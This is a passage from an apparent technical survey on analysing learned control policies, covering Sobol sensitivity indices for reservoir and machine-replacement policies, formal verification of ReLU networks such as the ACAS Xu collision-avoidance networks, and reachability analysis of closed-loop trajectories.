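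The policy's design may exaggerate both contrasts. All four releases use the same bumps and differ only in the heights w, so some similarity between reservoirs is built in. The derivative of an if-then rule is also zero except at a threshold, so a derivative calculated elsewhere would show no effect of storage, even though storage might vary enough between years to cross the threshold and change the release. Sobol indices calculated over the full range of storages would detect this effect.

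The analysis also does not prove that coordination caused the better results. Rougé, Reed and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination and control*, provide more direct evidence from the Upper Snake River in the western United States. Their hydrological model gave each reservoir an independent release rule. Morris screening showed that the parameters of downstream rules had little influence on the river because upstream releases dominated. During recent droughts and floods, the model produced shortages and flooding that the real operators had avoided. Adding simple coordination to a smaller model of the same reservoirs corrected these errors.

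### Does it matter how the policy was trained?

The sensitivity calculation requires only a policy's outputs, their derivatives and a sample of inputs. It can therefore apply to a network trained by policy gradient, although the Red River policies did not come from that method.

The type of function matters more. The sum of bumps is smooth, so a derivative describes a reasonable neighbourhood of each state. Many neural networks are flat pieces joined at edges, and the derivative changes abruptly from one piece to the next. Networks may also have thousands of inputs instead of seven. With 10,000 pixels, a Sobol analysis at n = 1,000 would take about 10 million queries, and the index of a single pixel would mean little. One can instead calculate an index for a group of inputs, such as the pixels in one part of the image.

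Policy gradient methods often produce a policy that samples its actions from a probability distribution, so the analyst must decide whether to study the average action or the probability of each action. Because training runs differ, two networks trained on the same task may have different sensitivities.

### When a forecast is worth having

Researchers later applied time-varying analysis to Conowingo Dam, on the lower Susquehanna River in the United States. They compared policies that used inflow forecasts for different lead times, separately and in combination. They then traced how two policies, one favouring hydropower and the other environmental objectives, used a forecast over time. The forecast's value varied greatly between objectives. It could also shrink or disappear when a constraint, such as the minimum water level or a spillway threshold, prevented the operator from acting on the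 forecast, particularly during extreme events, when one might expect it to help most.

An analysis of the network's raw output can miss such constraints. If a network outputs 900 units for a low forecast and 1,000 for a high one, but the outlet can pass only 800, the forecast changes the output without affecting the river. The analyst should therefore measure the action the environment executes.

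### Actions and long-run performance

The sensitivity of an action to its inputs differs from the sensitivity of long-run performance to the environment. To study performance on the Red River, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict, Coordination, & Control*, simulated the reservoirs in 1,000 alternative worlds that differed in seven hydrological and four socioeconomic factors. Average river flow and its year-to-year variation explained most failures to prevent floods. The same two factors explained failures to produce enough hydropower, but at opposite values. Failures to supply enough water depended mainly on demand from farms and other users.

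None of the policies observes water demand, so their actions have zero sensitivity to it. Yet whether the policies meet demand depends largely on the demand itself. Conversely, an input can change the action but have little effect on performance, for example when two actions are almost equally good.

The machine from earlier sections shows the same difference. Suppose its owner always replaces it when worn, the replacement cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 10, and the wear probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. Neither number is an input to the policy. The value of a good machine, however, depends on both:

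V(G) = (10 − 0.9 × wear × cost) / (0.1 + 0.09 × wear)

Wear accounts for 85% of the variance in this value, cost for 15%, and their interaction for less than 1%. Exact derivatives of the value can be computed for a small model like this one, but Sobol indices also work when the policy can only be evaluated by simulation. The simulator then has to run for every sampled pair of parameters, and long enough that random variation between runs is not mistaken for sensitivity.

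### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Few published studies appear to apply Sobol indices to policies trained by reinforcement learning. One example comes from climate research. In *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence*, Guan, Amoudruz and colleagues (2026) trained a network to correct simulations too coarse to represent small eddies. The network adjusts a coefficient that determines how strongly the missing eddies damp the simulated flow. Its inputs measure the intensity of rotation at each scale, from the largest eddies to the smallest the simulation can represent.

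The total and first-order Sobol indices were highest for the largest eddies. The next most influential inputs were those near the smallest visible scale, where energy passes between the visible and missing eddies. Intermediate scales had little effect. This agrees with the physics, since the large scales hold more than 92% of the kinetic energy. But a Sobol index depends on both how strongly the network responds to an input and how much that input varies, so the result alone does not show whether the network is especially responsive to large eddies or whether they vary more. The indices also measure influence on the coefficient, not on the accuracy of the simulated extremes.

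*Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models* (2025) instead uses Sobol indices to examine how uncertainty about the reward affects the policy that training produces. It trains a group of policies, fits a polynomial that predicts their action probabilities from the uncertain parts of the reward, and calculates the indices from the polynomial's coefficients. This covers a wider range of rewards than differentiating the trained weights, but it requires training many policies.

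*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) includes a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but uses Sobol indices to decide which of the more than 500 parameters in its reactor model to update from measurements. The formula for pairwise indices gives about a million model runs for 500 parameters at n = 1,000.

### Correlated inputs

The standard theory of Sobol indices assumes independent inputs, as *From Heat Stress to Perception* (2026) states, but the inputs to a policy are rarely independent. Suppose a release depends only on a reservoir's own storage, which has a correlation of 0.8 with upstream storage, and both are normally distributed. The first-order index of upstream storage is then 0.8², or 0.64, because upstream storage helps to predict the release. Its total index is zero because the policy does not use it.

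Drawing the inputs independently avoids this problem but creates impossible states. In the Red River policies, the sine and cosine together encode the date, so most independently drawn pairs correspond to no day of the year. Treating the date as a single input solves this. An analyst could likewise calculate one index for all the storages together, but would not learn which reservoir matters.

*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) uses a causal model of the inputs. In its irrigation example, humidity affects the policy both directly and through crop weight, so the method changes the humidity and lets the crop weight respond before querying the policy. The method requires knowing which inputs affect which others, but it learns the strength of each effect from data.

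Whether to vary inputs together or alone depends on the disturbance. If the weather becomes more humid, the crop weight will change too, so the analyst should vary both inputs together. If the humidity sensor is faulty, only its reading changes, and the analyst should vary that input alone, even if the resulting combination never occurs in normal operation.

### Discrete actions

If a policy replaces a machine when its wear gauge exceeds 0.5, the derivative of the action with respect to the gauge reading is zero everywhere except at 0.5. Wang and colleagues point out that the derivative is also zero for an input that the policy ignores, so they also measure how a change in the input affects the Q-value of the chosen action. But an input can change this Q-value without affecting which action is best. In irrigation, for example, pests reduce the crop's yield but do not change how much water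 it needs. Measuring the effect on the difference between the Q-values of the two best actions avoids this problem, because any change that is equal for both cancels out.

If a policy's actions are discrete, the analyst can calculate Sobol indices for each action separately, with an output of 1 when the policy chooses that action and 0 otherwise. Numbering the actions and analysing the variance of the number would make the result depend on an arbitrary order.

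### The choice of input distribution

Sobol indices depend on how much the analyst assumes each input varies. In the machine example, wear explained 85% of the variance when it could lie between 0.2 and 0.4. If better data narrow this range to between 0.28 and 0.32, wear's share falls to 18% and the replacement cost's share rises to 82%, even though the machine and the policy are unchanged.

Sampling inputs from the closed loop can also make a vital input seem unimportant. Suppose a drone's thrust changes by 100 units per metre of altitude error and by 10 units per metre per second of wind. The policy controls altitude so well that the error has a standard deviation of 1 cm, while the wind speed has a standard deviation of 1 metre per second. The variances they contribute are 1 and 100, so altitude's index is about 1%, even though the policy needs the altimeter to keep the error that small.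 Testing a wider range of altitudes would reveal the input's importance, but would include some states the drone seldom reaches.

### Small regions of abrupt change

Like an average optimality gap, a Sobol index can hide dangerous behaviour in a few states. Suppose a reservoir's release varies evenly between 0 and 100 with its storage, but rises by another 50 on the one day in 1,000 when the forecast exceeds a threshold. The forecast's total index is 0.003. An analyst who discards inputs with low indices would discard the forecast, even though it can raise the release by half the normal range.

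IMMM-SFA describes regional sensitivity analysis, which could help here. The analyst separates the runs with unacceptable outputs from the rest and compares each input's distribution in the two groups. In this example, every release above 100 would have an unusually high forecast. The comparison can reuse the runs from a Sobol analysis, so it needs no further simulation.

Like any random test, a Sobol analysis can detect a dependence only if some samples fall in the region where it occurs. With n = 1,000, the analysis draws 2,000 values of the forecast, so it would almost certainly miss a jump that occurred on one day in a million and estimate the total index as exactly zero.

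## Proofs about a single decision

Random sampling can miss a small region where a policy behaves badly. But a trained network is a fixed formula with known weights, so programs called network verifiers can analyse one decision over a whole region of inputs at once.

The user describes the decision with a set X of inputs to check and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The property holds if no input in X leads to an output in Y. For a machine with a wear gauge, X might contain all readings from 0.8 to 1, and Y all outputs that make the owner run the machine. If the network scores each action and the owner takes the one with the highest score, Y contains the outputs in which "run" scores at least as high as "replace".

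Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, state this condition in terms of sets: a network is safe if and only if the set of outputs it can produce from X does not overlap the unsafe set. Computing the output set exactly can take too long, so many verifiers prove the property by showing that an over-approximation of it does not overlap the unsafe set. If the over-approximation does overlap the unsafe set, the verifier has to compute a tighter one or find a real counterexample.

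### A proof for two neurons

Most verifiers are designed for networks of rectified linear units. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron is active in the first case and inactive in the second. Here is a network with two such neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is y ≤ 2.5.

Bound propagation calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer, from the ranges in the layer before. The simplest version uses intervals. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is too loose to show whether y can exceed 2.5. It is loose because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1, but the intervals don't capture that both neurons depend on the same x₂.

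A linear relaxation keeps track of this dependence. For z between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, and the bound improves from 4 to 3, which is still too high.

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each case separately. Once a neuron is known to be active or inactive, its formula is linear and needs no relaxation. The verifier might first split on the sign of x₁ + x₂. If the sum is negative, h₁ is zero, y equals h₂, and the interval bound of 2 is low enough. If the sum is positive, the relaxation still gives 3, so the verifier splits again.

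| Case | Formula for y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | h₂ | at most 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |

The exact maximum is therefore 2, which proves the property. The verifier needed only three of the four possible combinations of active and inactive neurons because it could discard one case early. In a large network, most of the saved computation comes from discarding cases early.

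A verifier can also split the input region. When x₁ is negative, intervals give y ≤ 2. When x₁ is positive, splitting again at x₂ = 0 and applying the relaxation to each half gives y ≤ 2.5. These bounds are also enough for a proof, although they do not give the exact maximum.

Mixed-integer programming, a standard tool of operations research, gives the solver one yes-or-no variable per neuron. Let a be 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. For z between −2 and 2, four linear constraints reproduce h = ReLU(z):

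h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. The solver maximises y under these constraints and finds a maximum of 2. If a could also be a fraction, adding the last two constraints would give 2h ≤ z + 2, which is the linear relaxation again. Solvers typically begin with this easier problem and then branch on the values of a.

Constraint solving searches directly for a counterexample. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapts the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programmes. It treats z and h as separate variables and at first leaves out the rule that connects them. It finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, including y > 2.5, and then repairs the neurons that break the rule. In the example, it might start with h₁ = 2.6 and x₁ + x₂ = 0. Repairing this neuron would require x₁ + x₂ = 2.6, which the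 inputs cannot reach, so the program tries other values. It splits a neuron into active and inactive cases only after five repairs to that neuron. If no case has a solution, the property is proved.

Bound propagation alone is sound but not complete. Adding exhaustive splitting over the neurons makes it complete, apart from rounding errors. Mixed-integer programming and constraint solving are also complete, with the same exception.

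### Why the problem is hard

A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Katz and colleagues prove that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no method is likely to avoid exponential work in every case.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can evaluate this clause:

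1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

For each clause, the network computes 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. It then adds up these results, so with 50 clauses its output reaches 50 only if every clause is satisfied. Extra neurons rule out inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach 50 could also solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

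A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on the input, but a proof that none exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases. However, the theorem concerns the worst case, and verifiers are often much faster on the networks that people train.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Many researchers have tested verifiers on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system whose table was compressed by supervised learning. After the single network of Julian and colleagues proved slow to run, the developers replaced it with 45 smaller ones. Each covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its inputs are the other five variables, which are the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and scores five advisories, with the lowest score being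 best: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Katz and colleagues used their program, Reluplex, to check ten properties of these networks in 2017.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| In similar encounters, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 |
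| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | proved for all |
| Six properties that each concern one network | 1 each | 4 proved, 1 violated, 1 timed out |

One of the four properties proved for a single network was that it advises a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left.

The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable because the stated property was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so a network that has just advised a turn may keep advising it even when the intruder is far away. The violation in the last row was a real error, in which the network's output did not match the table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

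At the time, these networks were an order of magnitude larger than any that other methods had verified. Reluplex also solved eight simpler test problems, of which a leading mixed-integer solver solved three within four hours and general-purpose constraint solvers solved at most two. The proofs were still slow, and the 41 in the first row took about 110 hours in total. Reluplex could finish them because fixing about 10% of the neurons often determined the state of the rest.

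Katz and colleagues also proved local robustness around a few arbitrarily chosen inputs. At one of them, it took six seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in the inputs alters the advisory, but four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. In a larger region, more neurons can switch between active and inactive.

The mathematical method is sound, but the program used ordinary floating-point arithmetic. It monitored rounding errors and corrected them when they grew too large, which the paper acknowledges is not a guarantee. These proofs therefore depend on the solver's numerical accuracy, unlike the checked certificates for tabulated policies.

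A network can satisfy properties like these and still differ widely from its table. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the table at its grid points. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of states where it advises "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it advises a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90% to 94% agreement on turns for their single network. The tables may also differ, since the 2026 version has about 450 million grid points instead of 120 million.

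Boniol and colleagues propose compressing the table without error. They write each grid point as 30 bits and store the states for each advisory in a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit at a time and merges identical branches. To check a property that forbids an advisory in certain states, a program intersects those states with the advisory's diagram. If the intersection is empty, the property holds. Because the table rounds every state to the nearest grid point, this check also covers states between grid points. However, the diagrams store only the final advisory, not the scores. The system described by Julian and colleagues needs the scores because it averages them over several possible states when its sensor readings are uncertain.

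### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Verifiers need only the final weights, so the same methods work on policies trained by reinforcement learning. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues trained 780 small networks to steer a wheeled robot towards a target without a map. They used three training methods, including PPO and a basic policy gradient method called Reinforce. Every network they kept had succeeded in at least 96% of training episodes.

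The property was that the robot never drives forward into an obstacle when it could turn away. A verifier usually took seconds to check it, and found that 752 of the 780 networks violated it for at least one sensor reading. Of the 28 that passed, 24 came from PPO, 4 from Reinforce, and none from DDQN, which learns the value of each action. Tests on a real robot confirmed some of the faults.

A single bad reading counts as a violation however rarely it occurs, so these results do not mean that 96% of the policies were likely to crash. They do show that success in training barely distinguished the policies that satisfied the property from those that did not. Adversarial search was less reliable than verification at finding violations. Each network underwent three collision checks, for obstacles straight ahead, slightly to the left and slightly to the right. The verifier found violations in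 2,126 of these checks, while adversarial search, which followed the network's gradients, found them in only 1,421.

### Checking a range of states instead of a single one

Choosing what to verify can be as difficult as verifying it. Most earlier work on computer-network controllers used point properties, where an engineer picks one state and specifies an acceptable action. For example, a video player with an almost empty buffer and a slow connection should not request the highest-quality video. Such a check covers only the area around that state, and the engineer has to know which states to check.

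Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, instead check relationships that should hold across a wide range of states. They run two copies of the same network side by side, one on a state x and the other on a slightly changed state x + s. For a policy π, a robustness property requires that

|π(x + s) − π(x)| < d for every x in the range and every allowed change s

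A monotonicity property limits how far the action may move the wrong way when one input changes in one direction. For example, if a video player measures a faster connection, it should not choose a much lower quality. The engineer can specify this property without knowing the right action in any particular state. Katz and colleagues had described a similar comparison between two copies of a network in 2017 but could prove such properties only for small networks.

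Verifiers handle linear inequalities more easily than the rule "take the action with the highest score". Zangooei and colleagues therefore list every pair of actions that would violate the property and ask the verifier a separate question about each. Pensieve, a policy for video streaming, chooses among six quality levels. If the property forbids drops of three or more levels, six pairs violate it. One question is whether any state makes the first copy of the policy choose 1440p while the second, which sees a slightly faster connection, chooses 480p. The property holds if the answer is no for all six pairs. Splitting the property this way introduces no approximation, but the number of questions grows with the number of actions. For a policy with 30 actions, one robustness property required 210 questions.

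### Failures in three network controllers

The 30-action policy belongs to CMARS, which allocates radio capacity to groups of mobile users. The study tested four CMARS networks, with two or three hidden layers and 15 or 30 capacity levels. All four violated all three properties it checked. For one network with 30 levels, the verifier ruled out 208 of the 210 forbidden jumps and found inputs that cause the other two. In one counterexample, a change of 0.001 in inputs scaled from 0 to 1 raised the allocation from 3 units to 29.

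This happened in a lightly loaded network with few active devices and no recent service failures. An engineer choosing states to check would probably focus on congestion and overlook this one. The researchers suggest that cases like this were rare in the training data.

Aurora, the third policy, decides how quickly a computer should send data. Its network outputs the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, from which Aurora samples its action. A positive action raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it. The properties forbid small input changes that move the mean from 0.25 or above to −0.25 or below. Such a change would raise the probability of slowing down from at most 31% to at least 69%. When each input could vary over the middle 70% of its range, all three verifiers proved all three properties. When the inputs could vary over their full range, one verifier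 found violations of all three properties, and the other two ran out of time.

The proofs covered the middle 70% of each of Aurora's nine inputs, which is only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the volume of the input space. They left out every state with even one extreme input. Many of these states may be rare or impossible, so they may occur less often than their volume suggests, but they are also the states in which training gives the least evidence of good behaviour.

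The study also compared two Pensieve networks, one with about a quarter as many weights as the other. Their rewards were nearly the same, but the verifier left about 45% fewer questions unresolved for the smaller network. A small network may therefore be the better choice for teams that need proofs, even if they could run a larger one. Violations generally became less common with more training, but the verifier found counterexamples for some questions where it had found the policy safe at an earlier stage.

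No single verifier was best. The study used one from each of the main families: Marabou for constraint solving, Gurobi for mixed-integer programming and Alpha-Beta-CROWN for bound propagation with branching. Only Gurobi solved every problem on the smaller CMARS networks. Marabou could not process the larger Pensieve network, and about 60% of the problems solved there were solved by only one of the other two verifiers. Alpha-Beta-CROWN worked better on these problems when it split the inputs instead of the neurons.

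A team with a large network can sometimes verify a smaller one in its place. Xiang and Shao combine a network and its compressed version into one network whose output is the difference between their outputs. A bound on this difference limits how far the large network's output can be from the small one's. If the small network's output never exceeds 2.3 and the two outputs differ by at most 0.2, the large network's output never exceeds 2.5. Xiang and Shao used this method to speed up verification of the ACAS Xu networks.

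Policies that choose discrete actions at random are also difficult to verify, because the softmax function that usually converts scores into probabilities is not piecewise linear, and most verifiers cannot represent it exactly. The networking study assumes that the deployed policy always takes its most probable action, which it describes as common practice. Its method therefore does not cover a policy that continues to sample from its learned probabilities.

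### Mapping the unsafe inputs

One counterexample does not show whether the network fails at a few isolated inputs or throughout a large region. Enumeration methods try to find all the inputs in X that lead to an unsafe output.

For example, the two-neuron network satisfies y ≤ 2.5 but violates the stricter property y ≤ 1.5. When both neurons are active, y equals 2x₁, so the stricter property fails where x₁ exceeds 0.75. When only one neuron is active, it fails in a small triangle near one of the two corners where x₁ = 1. The unsafe region consists of a trapezium and two triangles, which together cover 14% of the input square.

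Larger networks can have a vast number of these pieces. Enumerating them exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. Approximate methods find only most of the region. PREMAP uses linear bounds. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe also draw samples, so their results hold only with a stated probability. Marzari and colleagues compare these methods on VCAS, a small network for vertical collision avoidance, and on Dubins rejoin, a task in which an aircraft must return to formation.

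| Task | Method | Unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, giving up about a tenth of the unsafe region reduced the time from nearly two hours to between 0.3 and 13 seconds. These figures come from earlier work on ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, which the survey's lead author helped to develop, so an independent comparison would be useful.

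Whether 90% is enough depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to retrain the network on its failures can start with most of them. A safety system that overrides the network in unsafe states needs a map that includes every unsafe state, because it lets the network act everywhere else. An over-approximation of the unsafe region is better here, even though the system would sometimes override a safe action. In either case, the size of the region does not determine how often the policy fails, because that also depends on how often the closed loop visits the region.

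### What a one-step proof leaves open

A proof about the network alone uses no model of the environment. For example, a proof that a network always replaces a machine when its gauge reads above 0.8 remains valid even if machines wear out faster than expected. But it cannot show whether 0.8 is a sensible threshold or what happens after the replacement.

Leaving out the environment also makes some counterexamples hard to interpret. Pensieve's inputs include the connection speeds for the last eight video segments, and a verifier may consider sequences of speeds that would never occur. A proof for all sequences covers the realistic ones, but a counterexample may be impossible in practice. Zangooei and colleagues suggest excluding such cases with extra constraints, which requires someone to work out what is realistic. The problem is worse for recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory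 from one decision to the next. Marzari and colleagues point out that verification would require knowing which memory states real histories can produce, and that standard over-approximations may include many impossible states.

A proof that the ACAS Xu network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead does not show that the aircraft will turn early enough, or that a later right turn won't cancel a left turn made now. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, observe that most research on these networks has concerned such one-step properties, although the system's purpose is to avoid collisions. When they analyzed the closed loop, they found collisions even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

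## Proofs about whole trajectories

To prove that two aircraft never collide, a verifier needs a model of the environment that gives the next state for every state and action. Most methods combine this model with the network and compute reachable sets.

### Following a set of states forwards

Forward reachability starts from the set of permitted initial states. The verifier computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach in one step, then repeats the computation from that set, step by step, up to a chosen horizon. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, no trajectory becomes unsafe within the horizon.

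Suppose a robot is x metres from a wall, and a network with a single neuron chooses its movement u:

u = −0.5 × ReLU(x)

x′ = x + u

At each step, the robot covers half the remaining distance, so it never touches the wall. If it starts between 1 and 2 metres away, it is between 0.25 and 0.5 metres away after two steps.

The simplest calculation bounds the network and the robot separately. For x between 1 and 2, u lies between −1 and −0.5. Adding the lower limits of x and u, and then their upper limits, puts x′ between 0 and 1.5. In the second step, u lies between −0.75 and 0, so x′ lies between −0.75 and 1.5.

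| Steps | True distance from the wall | Distance according to intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.75 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.25 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 to 0.002 | −6.75 to 1.5 |

The lower limit of 0 after one step is impossible to reach, because it combines a starting distance of 1 metre with the movement that the network chooses at 2 metres. The second step starts from a set that already contains such impossible states and adds more. After two steps, the intervals include a position 75 cm behind the wall, so they cannot prove that the policy is safe, even though it is.

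### Keeping the sets tight

One remedy is to keep track of how the action depends on the state. For positive x, ReLU(x) equals x, so the two formulas combine into x′ = 0.5x, and the interval bounds are then exact. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how a verifier can do this automatically by treating the network and the equations of motion as a single function and bounding its output.

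If a neuron may be either active or inactive, the verifier can use a linear relaxation. If we ignore the wall and let x range from −1 to 2, ReLU(x) lies between x and 2(x + 1)/3. Substituting these bounds into the equation of motion puts x′ between (2x − 1)/3 and x/2. Over the whole range of x, x′ therefore lies between −1 and 1, which is exact here. Bounding x and ReLU(x) by separate intervals gives a wider range for x′, from −2 to 2.

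The shape of the sets matters too, because a box cannot represent how the state variables depend on each other. Suppose the dynamics rotate a square of states by 45° at each step. If a verifier encloses each result in an upright box, the sides of the box grow by a factor of 1.41 per step. After eight steps, the true square is back in its starting position, but the box is 16 times as wide. Tilted shapes avoid this growth but take more computation.

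Partitioning splits the starting set and follows each piece separately. If the robot's starting range is cut into ten equal pieces, even separate intervals give a distance between 0.15 and 0.60 after two steps, close to the true range of 0.25 to 0.5. The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of state variables, because ten pieces per variable make 100 pieces for two variables and a trillion for the twelve variables of a quadrotor.

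*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) compares these remedies on a double integrator, a simple system in which the policy sets the acceleration of a moving point. The policy is a network with two layers of five neurons. The error is the area of the computed box divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, minus one.

| Method | Network and dynamics | Time | Error |
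|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | separate | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| CL-SG-IBP | separate | 0.888 s | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | together | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 pieces | together | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | together | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 pieces | together | 670.26 s | 12 |

Reach-LP uses linear relaxation, and Reach-SDP uses a tighter relaxation that takes far longer to solve. With the starting set split into 16 pieces, Reach-LP was about six times as accurate as Reach-SDP without splitting, and took less than a hundredth of the time. The errors are large partly because the error measure grows without limit if the true set shrinks towards a point. After ten steps, the robot's interval is more than 8,000 times as wide as its true range.

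### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop of the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks by searching backwards from collisions, because the set of collisions is far smaller than the set of permitted starting states.

A collision here means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. A permitted start is any state in which they are more than 60,760 feet apart, about 10 nautical miles, because the system is inactive beyond that distance. The analysis assumed that:

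- the intruder flies straight at a constant speed;
- the aircraft under control, the ownship, also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory exactly and at once;
- the sensors are perfect.

A real system has to cope with worse conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

The method rounds each state to a grid before giving it to the network. The network then behaves like a lookup table, so running it once for each grid cell gives every output it can produce. The method therefore needs no bounds on the neurons and works for networks of any size or type.

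The program divides the collision states into small pieces and traces each piece back one second at a time. Suppose the aircraft collide just after the ownship has followed a strong left advisory for one second. The turn rate is fixed during that second, so the equations of motion are linear, and the program can compute where the aircraft were at the start of it. It then runs the networks on every grid cell in that set. If a network advises a strong left turn in a cell, the cell could have led to the collision, and the search continues from there. Otherwise, the program discards the cell. The previous advisory determines which network is in use, so the program must try all five possibilities at each step. The search ends when no cells remain or when it finds a path from a permitted start to a collision.

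### The collisions that Bak and Tran found

The first attempt covered all speeds, from 100 to 1,200 ft/s for the ownship and from 0 to 1,200 ft/s for the intruder. Cells of 500 feet, 100 ft/s and 1.5° gave 1,267,200 pieces to trace. The program usually found a collision within a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed these cases without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship. The system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship cannot get out of the way in time. A longer range might fix this. In a more worrying case, the intruder approaches from behind, and the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into danger. Designers often judge such systems by comparing the number of collisions in simulations with and without the system. A system can do well by this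 measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

Many of the failures involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and halved the grid spacing for position and speed. The program traced 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors and proved the rounded system safe. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, and Bak and Tran used a finer grid to find a real collision at 964 ft/s.

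Restricting the intruder's speed instead did not eliminate the collisions. In one 159-second encounter, the intruder flew at only 390 ft/s. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180° to 180°. These two angles are the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a likely cause of the collision. A local robustness test would probably miss the problem because it compares only inputs that are numerically close.

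### How random simulation compared

Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for level flight and another 100 batches for encounters with changing vertical separation. They drew the starting conditions uniformly from the whole operating range.

| | Level flight | Changing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest ownship speed in a simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
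| Highest ownship speed in a collision found by backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

With an average of 0.07 collisions per batch, about 93% of batches would contain none, so a tester who ran one batch would probably conclude that the system was safe when the vertical separation was changing. Even 150 million simulations of each kind missed the collisions at high ownship speeds. In level flight, the slowest intruder in any simulated collision flew at 928 ft/s, far above the 390 ft/s in the case the backward search found.

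These rates do not predict accidents, since real encounters are not spread evenly over all speeds and angles. Bak and Tran also did not try guided searches for failures in simulation, which might have found more collisions than uniform sampling did.

### Why the proof covers only the rounded system

Rounding a network's inputs can change the action it chooses. Suppose a network replaces a machine whenever the machine's wear gauge reads above 0.51, and a verifier rounds readings to the nearest 0.1. At 0.52, the actual network replaces the machine, but the network with rounded inputs receives 0.5 and keeps it running. A proof about the network with rounded inputs therefore does not apply to the actual network in that state.

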